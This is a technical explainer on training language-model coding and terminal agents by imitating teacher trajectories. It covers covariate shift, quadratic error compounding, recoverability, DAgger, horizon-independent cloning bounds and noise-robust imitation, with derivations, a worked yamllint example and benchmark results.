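# Compounding errors and covariate shift in behavior cloning of language-model agents

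## Training an agent by imitating recorded runs

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. A coding agent, for example, searches a repository, opens files, edits them and runs tests until it submits a fix. A common way to train such an agent is to record a stronger model doing similar tasks and train the weaker model to reproduce the recordings. Robotics researchers call this behavior cloning, while people who train language models mostly call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The stronger model is the teacher (the "expert" in older papers) and the model in training is the student.

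A well-known weakness of this method is that the recordings cover only situations the teacher got into. A student that makes a small mistake can land in a situation that no recording covers, act badly there, and move even further from the recordings. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes this drift for robots and virtual characters. It also affects language models, with the added complication that the agent's own words become part of the situation.

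### Turns, trajectories and states

An agent works in turns. In each one, the model writes a response, usually some reasoning followed by an action such as a shell command. The environment executes the action and returns an observation, such as a directory listing or an error message. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of turns. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory, and producing one is called a rollout. The number of turns in a task is its horizon. Software-engineering tasks can take up to 80 turns, according to *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The command-line recordings in *Terminal-World* (2026) average about 13 steps, while recordings of the tasks designed for *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) average 52.8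 turns.

The state is whatever the next action depends on. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write it as the whole history so far:

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the task description, $a_t$ is the model's response at turn $t$, including its reasoning, and $o_t$ is the observation that follows. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each response in each state.

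A language model's input normally includes its whole transcript, whereas a state in the textbook picture is something like a car's position and speed, regardless of how the car got there. If the model wrote at turn 3 that the bug must be in the parser, that sentence is still in its input at turn 20. As Lauffer and colleagues point out, a student can therefore drift from its teacher in what it has written as well as in what it has done to the code.

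Edited files, installed packages and running processes affect what the next command returns, even when the transcript doesn't mention them. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted a teacher to take over from a student's failed attempts at terminal tasks, so they saved both the interaction history and a snapshot of the virtual machine to recreate the point of failure.

### The training objective

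Behavior cloning raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actions, in the states the teacher visited. An action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so its probability is a product of token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of teacher trajectories the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m_t} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j}\right)$$

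where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $T$ is the number of turns in trajectory $\tau$, and $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th of the $m_t$ tokens in the teacher's response at turn $t$. This is ordinary next-token prediction, applied to transcripts of an agent at work.

During training, the history $s_t$ that each prediction is conditioned on is always the teacher's. If the student would have written a different command at turn 5, the training text at turn 6 still continues from the teacher's command. The loss has no term for what the student's own choice would have led to. Once the agent runs by itself, $s_t$ increasingly consists of its own choices and their results.

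The sum covers only the teacher's responses. The task description and the observations stay in the context, where the student can use them, but a loss mask sets their contribution to the sum to zero. The environment produces the observations, so there is little reason to train the student to write them. Masks can also be more selective. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, multiply each turn's loss by a weight of 0 or 1, which lets them leave a teacher's wrong step in the context without training the student to repeat it. Xie and colleagues mask a student's entire failed attempt and train only on the teacher's continuation.

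The student is trained to imitate everything left unmasked in a run, good or bad, so it learns the run's pointless detours along with its result. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) starts from this problem and presents a method for building cleaner recordings of bug fixes.

### Keeping the runs that pass

Because teachers sometimes fail, most training pipelines filter their recordings. They usually run the teacher one or more times on each task, apply a verifier (an automatic check such as a set of unit tests) to the final result, and train only on the trajectories that pass. This is called rejection sampling, or "filtered behavior cloning" in *FailForge* (2026). *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes it as common practice for coding models.

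The filter discards many runs. For *Marathoner* (2026), the teacher Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and 40,820 runs passed every test. By Slinko and colleagues' count, about 61% of the runs for SWE-smith, a large set of synthetic software bugs, were discarded. The filter can also remove hard tasks entirely. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, the two teachers never produced a passing fix for 70.2% and 64.7% of the tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of real Python issues, so those tasks contributed no training data.

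Two benchmarks supply many of the scores in this literature:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-reviewed GitHub issues from Python projects, and an agent solves one if its code change passes tests it cannot see.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, as Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, describe it, consists of 89 hand-made, human-verified command-line tasks, each in its own container with its own tests.

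SWE-bench Verified scores call for some caution, and OpenAI has stopped reporting them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and that every frontier model tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or problem texts from memory. The benchmark is probably still useful for comparing two students that share a base model and differ only in training data, since both start with the same memorized material. Comparisons between base models are less reliable.

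### The wrong file

Suppose a user reports that yamllint, a checker for configuration files, disregards its `ignore` setting when the setting is a list of patterns. The fault is in `config.py`, which accepts only a single string. In every recorded run on this kind of problem, the demonstrator searched for the setting's name and opened the right file. The trained agent does the same search but opens `linter.py`, which uses the setting but does not contain the fault. The agent must now choose its next step.

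Opening `linter.py` is the kind of mistake any trained predictor sometimes makes. The agent was in a familiar kind of state, with a bug report and some search results, and chose the wrong action. More recordings or a bigger model should make such mistakes rarer. A developer can estimate how often they happen without running the agent, by checking the student's predictions on teacher trajectories held out of training.

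Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the student reaches when it acts. After the mistake, the context holds a couple of hundred lines of `linter.py` and perhaps a sentence in which the agent explains why that file looks promising. No recording contains anything like it. An agent can also reach an unrecorded state without making a mistake, for example by sensibly starting with the project's tests when the teacher never did.

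Failure to recover concerns what the agent does after that. It could notice that `linter.py` only uses the setting, go to `config.py`, and lose a turn or two. It could also keep reading, edit the wrong file, and write a test that passes for the wrong reason. Neither course appears in the recordings, so which one the agent takes depends on what it learned elsewhere, such as in pretraining, and how well that carries over.

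An agent can leave the recorded path and recover easily, so drift is not always harmful. Errors compound when an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely or more serious, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. Collecting more runs that go straight to `config.py` will make the first mistake less likely, but it adds no state in which `linter.py` is open. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, does add such states, because the teacher labels the states that the student visits.

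The yamllint bug comes from a transcript that Lauffer and colleagues print in full, and the real student failed in a slightly different way. It was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It spent 29 turns reading `cli.py`, `linter.py` and `config.py`, mostly in blocks of fifty lines, and reread the last two files. The faulty lines had been in its context more than once. Claude then took over, read to the end of `config.py`, identified the cause and fixed the bug.

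Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the student's failures on SWE-bench Verified. Among the failed runs that ended without a submitted fix, 58% were stuck in a loop like this. Opening the wrong file is an easy case to reason about, but only 2.7% of the failed fixes that the student submitted had changed the wrong file.

### What the filters remove

A unit test checks only the end of a run, so some bad runs pass. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, 7.6% of one teacher's passing runs and 9.3% of the other's had used up a budget of 100 steps without finishing normally, and passed more or less by accident. The paper's method builds each recording from the shortest segments that still make adequate progress toward the fix. Students trained on these recordings scored up to 10.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than students trained on all passing runs, and each attempt cost about 15% less to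 run.

But these preferences can strip the yamllint recordings of examples where a teacher recovers from a mistake. Suppose a teacher opened `linter.py`, noticed the mistake and went back. That run is longer than one that went directly to `config.py`, so a rule that favors short runs drops it. If the detour used up the teacher's remaining turns, the tests fail and the verifier drops the run instead. In the runs that remain, every teacher opens the right file. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) also criticizes filtering for success because it can remove the interactions an agent needs to learn diagnosis and adaptation.

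Keeping only successful runs reduces the teacher's errors but does not remove them all, because a run can pass despite errors. Slinko and colleagues had a critic model label the individual steps of 10,000 teacher runs, and it marked 4.1% of steps as harmful in passing runs and 7.1% in failing ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the critic caught only 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labeled sample.

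It is unclear how much this lowers benchmark scores, because the experiments disagree. Slinko and colleagues trained a 32B model on 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing runs, and it solved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.9% when trained on the passing runs alone. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), keeping only passing runs made almost no difference on the easier set of tasks (56.4 with the filter, 56.0 without) and helped on the harder set (55.4 against 53.2), though the reported spread on each score is two to three points. In *Terminal-World*, models trained with failed runs scored higher. An 8B student trained on all 5,700 runs scored 15.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one trained on a reduced set of 2,300 scored 12.4%, and one trained on 2,300 successful runs scored 10.1%. *Terminal-World* attributes this to failed runs covering harder tasks and containing more error correction. The experiment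 cannot separate those two causes, and the gap between the last two scores is two tasks out of 89.

Masking offers a way to keep failed runs without teaching their errors. When Slinko and colleagues trained on all 10,000 runs but masked the steps in failing runs that a critic flagged as harmful, the model scored 32.2%, which is 1.3 points higher than training on successes only (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The gain was small, and the critic missed most of the errors. Perhaps more surprisingly, training on 5,000 failing runs alone, without masking, raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, so much of what a student model learns from its teacher evidently does not depend on the run having succeeded.

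### Why developers still use it

Cloning takes relatively little compute and gives a dense training signal, since every token of the teacher's response is a target. Reinforcement learning on test results, as Li and colleagues note, typically yields one success-or-failure signal for an entire trajectory and needs groups of rollouts for each task. If every rollout in a group fails, the group provides no useful gradient. Imitation is often used as a first stage because a student that has imitated a teacher will succeed at least some of the time, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 9B model on 6,000 demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning, and the two stages together raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 34.8%.

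Imitation alone can also produce large gains. Pi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning to raise a 32B model's score on the same benchmark from 3.4% to 27.4%. Gains of that size depend on the base model having much left to learn from the recordings. *Tmax* (2026) reports that older fine-tuning data does not improve the newer Qwen 3.5 9B, although Zou and colleagues did improve a 27B model of that generation with 2,852 long recordings from a recent teacher.

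## How small errors grow over a long task

A student can agree with its teacher in 99 of 100 recorded situations and still perform badly on a long task. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a model that learned to steer in a racing video game from recordings of a person driving. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its error on the training data, so it had not overfitted. But when it drove by itself, it failed three or four times per lap, and training on more recordings did not fix this.

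Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a student errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of turns, the number of mistakes it makes in a task of $T$ turns can grow with $T^2\varepsilon$. If errors did not compound, it would make about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes, or half a mistake in 50 turns at an error rate of 1%.

### Where the two factors of T come from

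Suppose each turn has a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a useful turn and 1 for a wasted or harmful one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total penalty when policy $\pi$ acts for $T$ turns. The teacher's policy is $\pi^*$ and the student's is $\hat\pi$. The teacher always takes the same action in a given state. In the states the teacher reaches, the student picks a different action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per turn.

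Until its first error, the student has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in the teacher's states and the limit of $\varepsilon$ applies. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so over $T$ turns the chance that the student leaves the teacher's path is at most $T\varepsilon$. This gives the first factor of $T$.

After that error the student may be in a state that no recording covers, and $\varepsilon$ puts no limit on what it does there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every turn that is left. There are at most $T$ of those, which supplies the second factor:

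$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \underbrace{T\varepsilon}_{\text{chance of leaving the path}} \times \underbrace{T}_{\text{cost after leaving}} = J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ on every turn, the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is about twice as large as necessary, because an error on turn $t$ spoils only $T-t+1$ turns, and adding these up gives $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the theorem with $\varepsilon$ as an average over the teacher's turns. All the errors could then fall on the first turn and spoil all $T$ turns, so the full $T^2\varepsilon$ is needed.

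The same result follows from tracking the drift. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) measures the distance $\Delta_t$ between the states two policies reach at turn $t$, and shows that it grows by at most $\varepsilon_t$, the difference between the policies on that turn: $\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$. The drift can grow in proportion to $t$, so its sum over the task can grow with the square of the task's length. The paper studies reinforcement learning on recorded dialogues, which has the same weakness as cloning because the model trains on conversations it did not steer. In its example, a math tutor trained only on error-free histories makes a small logical error in its first turn.

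When the bound is applied to language models, $\varepsilon$ in practice has to mean the share of turns on which the student does something materially different from the teacher, such as opening another file. Wording the reasoning differently is technically a different action too, but if it counted as an error, $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. Santana lists several reasons why $\varepsilon$ is never zero, including limited model capacity, too few demonstrations and environments that respond differently to the same action.

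### A task that reaches the bound

The Harvard lecture *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example with three states and two actions, small enough to check by hand. It counts rewards instead of costs. The agent starts in $s_0$. Action $a_1$ takes it to $s_1$, where it earns 1 point per turn and stays by taking $a_2$. Taking $a_2$ in $s_0$ leads to $s_2$, where it earns nothing and stays as long as it keeps taking $a_2$. The teacher goes straight to $s_1$ and collects $T-1$ points.

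Suppose training produces a student that behaves as follows:

- in $s_0$ it takes $a_1$ with probability $1 - T\varepsilon$ and $a_2$ with probability $T\varepsilon$
- in $s_1$ it takes $a_2$, like the teacher
- in $s_2$ it also takes $a_2$, although the teacher would take $a_1$.

In the teacher's states, this student can err only on the first turn. Its average error rate over $T$ turns is $T\varepsilon / T = \varepsilon$. The mistake in $s_2$ does not count toward the average, because the teacher never goes there. But with probability $T\varepsilon$ the student ends up in $s_2$ and earns nothing at all, so its expected score is

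$$(1 - T\varepsilon)(T-1) = (T-1) - \varepsilon T(T-1)$$

With $T = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the student loses 24.5 of the teacher's 49 points. A test on held-out teacher runs would show 99% agreement.

The example is somewhat artificial. Every recording begins with $a_1$, so a student could learn the right first move from a single run and never reach $s_2$. The example proves that a low error rate on the teacher's states does not by itself rule out a quadratic loss, but it doesn't establish how often cloning produces such a student.

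### What a 1% error rate costs

Most tasks fall somewhere between a student that never recovers and one that recovers at once. A simple model covers the whole range. On each turn, an agent that is on course goes off course with probability $\varepsilon$, and an agent that is off course gets back with probability $r$. If $q_t$ is the chance of being off course at turn $t$, then

$$q_t = (1-r)\,q_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-q_{t-1}), \qquad q_0 = 0$$

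and the sum of $q_t$ over the task is the expected number of turns spent off course. When $r = 0$, the sum is $T - (1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the results are:

| Chance of getting back, per turn | 50-turn task | 100-turn task | 200-turn task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 37.2 | 114.3 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 28.7 | 75.9 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
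| Each error costs one turn | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Without recovery, going from 50 to 100 turns multiplies the lost turns by 3.4. Purely quadratic growth would multiply them by 4, but some runs have already gone off course and cannot do so again. Growth is close to quadratic while the task is short compared with $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 turns here. In much longer tasks, nearly every run is off course by the end, so each extra turn adds about one lost turn. The bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ is uninformative well before tasks get that long, because at 100 turns it already equals 100, the entire task.

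Even a weak ability to recover greatly reduces the loss. In a 100-turn task, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the expected loss from 37.2 turns to 21.5. Keeping the error rate at 1% but giving the agent a 10% chance per turn of getting back on course reduces it to 8.4. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a toy model in which all off-course states are equally hard to leave. But they suggest that a developer who looks only at the rate of first mistakes could miss the easier way to improve the agent.

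Ross and colleagues quote a formula from a 2006 paper by Kääriäinen that gives exactly the numbers in the 1% row. The formula is for a program that learns to predict the next item in a sequence with the correct previous item as its input, which is also how language models train. The same numbers would result in a sequence with two possible values if an error flipped every later prediction until a second error flipped them back.

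### Recoverability

How much a mistake costs depends partly on whether anyone could still repair it. Ross and colleagues capture this with a quantity they call $u$, which later papers call $\mu$, the recoverability parameter. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards:

$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a}\left[\,Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))\,\right]$$

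$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the teacher finish the task. The maximum is over all actions in all states the student can reach.

When a coding agent opens `linter.py` instead of `config.py`, a teacher who takes over can open the right file on the next turn, so the mistake wastes about one turn. Mistyped commands and bad edits to files under version control are similar. But if the agent deletes a customer's only copy of some data, even an excellent teacher cannot recover it. Submitting an unfinished fix may be just as harmful, since it ends the run before the teacher can correct it. For mistakes the teacher cannot undo, $\mu$ can be as large as the number of turns remaining.

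Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T \varepsilon'$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the student's error rate in the states that the student itself reaches. The proof imagines a series of handovers. First the teacher does the whole task. Then the student takes turn 1 and the teacher does the rest, then the student takes turns 1 and 2, and so on until the student does everything. Moving the handover one turn later adds at most $\mu$, and only if the student disagrees with the teacher on that turn. Adding up the $T$ moves gives $\mu T\varepsilon'$. If $\mu$ is a small constant, the cost grows in proportion to the length of the task.

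Cloning can fail even where mistakes are easy to repair, as the three-state task shows. Suppose $a_1$ leads from $s_2$ back to $s_1$. A teacher who took over after a wrong first move would then lose a single point, so $\mu = 1$. The cloned student still loses 24.5 points, because it takes $a_2$ in $s_2$ every time. Its error rate is 1% in the states the teacher visits and 50% in the states it visits itself. Cloning controls the first rate, but the proof requires the second to be low. DAgger's guarantee of linear growth depends on both training on the student's own states and a small $\mu$.

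Ross and colleagues describe recovery as a return, within a few steps, to states close to those the teacher would have been in. A language-model agent's transcript never quite returns to such states, because the mistaken steps stay in it. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the quadratic argument to cloned web agents. The definition of $\mu$ also carries over, since it compares costs rather than states. If the teacher can fix a bug just as well with a useless file in its context, the mistake of opening that file did little harm.

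Because $\mu$ is a maximum, it is also very sensitive to rare actions. An agent with an unrestricted shell can usually delete the whole project, so its $\mu$ is high even if it never does so. The average cost of the mistakes an agent actually makes is probably more useful for judging it. A developer can also lower $\mu$ without training, for example by taking snapshots or requiring approval before a deletion.

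Bagnell suggests that $T$ is best understood as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can do damage, which may be much shorter than the task. If a 100-turn job consists of ten unrelated jobs of ten turns each, a mistake in one of them spoils at most ten turns. At a 1% error rate, the worst case falls from 100 lost turns to 10.

### Success as p to the power t

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified grade each attempt only as a pass or a fail, so deviating from the teacher early can lower the score no more than deviating late. The second factor of $T$ therefore drops out, and the student's success rate can fall below the teacher's by at most $T\varepsilon$, which bounds the chance that the student ever deviates.

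A better-known argument about long tasks is also based only on whether an error ever happens. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets all $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has used this reasoning to argue that language models that write one token at a time "are doomed". In his version, each token has some chance $e$ of being a fatal error, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. If $e$ is 1 in 10,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time.

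Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task an agent can complete with success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$, this gives about 69 turns. At 90% accuracy per turn it gives about 7, and at 99.9% about 693. Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging, because an improvement that looks negligible on a single-step test can let an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

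The formula holds only if the chance of an error is the same on every turn, whatever happened before, and every error is fatal. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration. When they had models keep a running sum over many turns, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own earlier mistakes were in the context. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether $(1-e)^n$ fits the results of systems that check their work with a verifier better than a model in which errors can be repaired.

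Because of these assumptions, the formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that can recover from a mistake, such as by going back after opening the wrong file, and overestimates it for an agent whose accuracy drops after its first mistake.

Covariate shift is a separate problem in which the agent's error rate depends on the states it has reached. The $p^t$ argument assumes that the agent is as reliable on turn 50 as on turn 1, regardless of which states were in its training data. That argument therefore applies equally to the teacher, or to a person copying out a long list of numbers.

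A falling success rate on longer tasks isn't evidence of covariate shift, since a constant error rate would produce the same decline. To tell the two causes apart, a developer has to compare the agent's error rate in states like those the teacher visited with its error rate after it has left those states.

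## When imitation alone should be enough

The quadratic bound takes the student's error rate per turn as given and doesn't specify how that rate depends on the number of training recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) derives this relationship for cloning with log loss, the loss that language models train on. Under certain conditions, the error rate falls as tasks get longer, fast enough to cancel a factor of $T$ in the bound. A developer then needs only more recordings, and asking the teacher for corrections has no general advantage.

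### Fitting whole runs

Suppose the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, and let $\rho$ be the chance that the student departs from the teacher at least once during a run. As in the derivation of the quadratic bound, only runs with a departure can have a higher penalty than the teacher's, and the difference is at most $R$, the largest total penalty possible in a run. The student's expected penalty is therefore at most $R\rho$ above the teacher's, however many turns the task has.

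The recordings put a limit on $\rho$. Student and teacher are in the same states until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is acting. A student that departs from the teacher in 5% of its own runs will also disagree with the teacher somewhere in 5% of the teacher's runs. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training could produce and $|\Pi|$ their number, and suppose for now that none of them acts at random. A policy with departure rate $\rho$ agrees with all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. The chance that any policy this bad gets through is at most $|\Pi|e^{-\rho n}$. Setting that equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ gives

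$$\rho = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of turns does not appear in this formula. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for students that choose their actions at random, as language models do. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the expected total penalty, as before. On a pass-or-fail task $R$ is 1. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the student's success rate is at most 8.5 points below the teacher's, whether the task takes 10 turns or 500.

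The proof depends on the fact that log loss, summed over a run, equals the negative log probability of the whole run, apart from a constant for the environment's responses, which the student does not control. Training therefore picks the student that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

In the three-state task, the student with a 1% average error rate over 50 turns took the wrong first action half the time. Such a student would produce 20 correct first actions in a row about once in a million attempts, so with 20 recordings log loss would strongly favor a student that starts correctly. To fit $n$ recordings well, a student's chance of a wrong first action has to be roughly $1/n$ or less. Averaged over $T$ turns, that is an error rate $\varepsilon$ of $1/(nT)$, and the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ becomes $T/n$. The quadratic bound is still correct, but $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the task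 gets longer.

### Conditions on the student and its training

The main condition, called realizability, is that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's behavior exactly. The student should also use the same weights on every turn, as language models do. With a separate policy for each turn, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$ and bring back a factor of $T$.

The bound shows how the error depends on the length of the task, but it can't tell us how many recordings to collect. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, so taken literally the bound would require billions of recordings.

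Training also has to get close to the lowest loss the student could reach. Foster and colleagues show that any shortfall adds to the bound in proportion to $R$, with no extra factor of $T$. But they measure the shortfall over a whole run, so a student that is 0.001 short per token is short by 2 over 2,000 tokens, which is enough to make the bound useless on a pass-or-fail task.

Filtering by test results may break the realizability condition. If a teacher solves a task in half its attempts and the developer keeps only the successful ones, the student trains on recordings of a teacher that appears always to succeed. To match that teacher, the student would have to tell in advance which choices will work, which the real teacher could not do.

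### Scores on every turn and teachers that act at random

When each turn can add a penalty of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. DAgger's guarantee grows at the same rate when mistakes are easy to repair. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate on every problem, even if it can query the teacher in any state the student reaches, though corrections can still help on particular problems.

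Most language-model teachers sample their responses, so they do not always act the same way in the same state. For such teachers the main term of the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the teacher's random choices change the result it can expect. Halving this term takes four times as many recordings, compared with twice as many for a deterministic teacher. On pass-or-fail tasks $\sigma^2$ is at most 1, so the length of the task still makes no difference. With penalties on every turn it can be as large as $T^2$, and the number of recordings needed can then grow with the square of the task's length. Querying the teacher does not remove this growth either.

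A teacher that sometimes picks a hopeless approach by chance has a high $\sigma^2$ and is harder to imitate than a teacher with a $\sigma^2$ near zero, which varies only the wording of its reasoning.

### What happened when tasks got longer

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural-network teachers in four environments. They gave each student the same architecture as its teacher and kept the total reward on the same scale at every horizon. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between student and teacher stayed about the same for the robot and narrowed slightly for Beamrider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more training examples.

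The gap widened a little with length in a simple driving task, and clearly in a task where a small GPT-2-style model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex policy. Their evidence is that the teacher's weights grew with sequence length, but the size of the weights is only an indirect measure of complexity.

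Software tasks are probably more like the brackets than the walking robot. The robot does much the same thing at step 400 as at step 40, while a 200-turn bug fix usually involves planning and bookkeeping that a 20-turn fix does not. In the theory, a harder task can need a larger $\Pi$, so a developer cannot count on long tasks needing no more recordings than short ones.

Held-out loss was a good indicator of performance in the walking task. During a training run on 500 recordings of 500 steps each, the student's reward rose as its log loss on unseen teacher runs fell. The low error rate in the three-state example was misleading because it was averaged over turns and did not reflect how little probability the student gave to the recorded first move.

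### Teachers that make mistakes

The results so far compare the student with the teacher as recorded, mistakes included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a developer who wants the student to do as well as the teacher would without its mistakes. In their model, the teacher takes its intended action with probability $1-\eta$ on each step, and an action drawn from some noise distribution with probability $\eta$. If the learner knows $\eta$ and the noise distribution, cloning achieves

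$$D \lesssim (1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the student's runs and those of the noise-free teacher. It is 0 if the two produce the same runs equally often and 1 if they have no runs in common. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor, and $\kappa$ limits how likely the noise can make an action compared with the policies themselves. For deterministic policies, $\kappa$ is 1. Without such a limit, the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and still grows exponentially with $T$.

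With $\eta = 0.05$, the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$ is about 14 for a 50-step task and about 32,000 for a 200-step task, and the number of recordings needed grows by the same factor. With $\eta = 0.01$, the factors are only 1.7 and 7.6, so noise does little harm until it occurs about once per run. Steps can also be tokens, as in the paper's experiments. One bad token in 10,000 gives a factor of about 7 over a run of 20,000 tokens.

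The growth is exponential because clean recordings become rare as runs get longer. At 5% noise, 7.7% of 50-step runs contain no noisy action, but only about 1 in 28,500 of the 200-step runs do. In the worst case, a single noisy action takes the run off the intended path permanently, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how that path ends. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in this case.

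Real recordings are probably much less damaging than this. Slinko and colleagues' critic model flagged harmful steps in passing runs at a rate close to the 5% in the example, but the teacher had either repaired the damage or finished despite it. The developer also knows from the tests which runs went well, and the theorem assumes no such information. A developer who only needs a student as good as the noisy teacher doesn't face the exponential factor, because the bound for teachers that act at random applies.

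Querying the teacher in the student's own states removes the exponential factor even if the teacher is just as noisy. The run executes the student's actions, so a bad label does not change which state comes next. The corresponding factor is $(1+\eta\kappa)/(1-\eta)^2$, or about 1.2 at 5% noise, regardless of task length.

Sriraman and colleagues also give a complete algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). To bring $D$ below a target $d$, it needs on the order of

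$$\frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{d^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

rounds, each consisting of one student run with the teacher's labels. Going from 50 to 200 steps multiplies this by 16, whereas it multiplies the factor for cloning by about 2,200. NAIL also has to know the noise in advance. A variant works without that knowledge if the noise-free teacher is deterministic and the right action always remains more likely than any single wrong one.

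### NAIL on arithmetic and word problems

The algorithm in the proof keeps a separate weight for every candidate policy, which is impossible for a language model, so Sriraman and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent in their experiments. The student writes a response by always choosing its most likely token. In NAIL-F, the noisy teacher supplies a token at each position, and the student trains on those tokens. In NAIL-R, the teacher instead scores tokens sampled from the student. Standard on-policy distillation differs mainly in that the student writes the response by random sampling.

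In the arithmetic task, a one-layer transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down each running total. Each total in the recorded solutions had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random digit, and after one wrong total all later ones were random too, so only about 0.3% of the solutions were entirely correct. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest. At some intermediate settings, a little noise helped cloning, possibly because it exposed the student to some states off the correct path.

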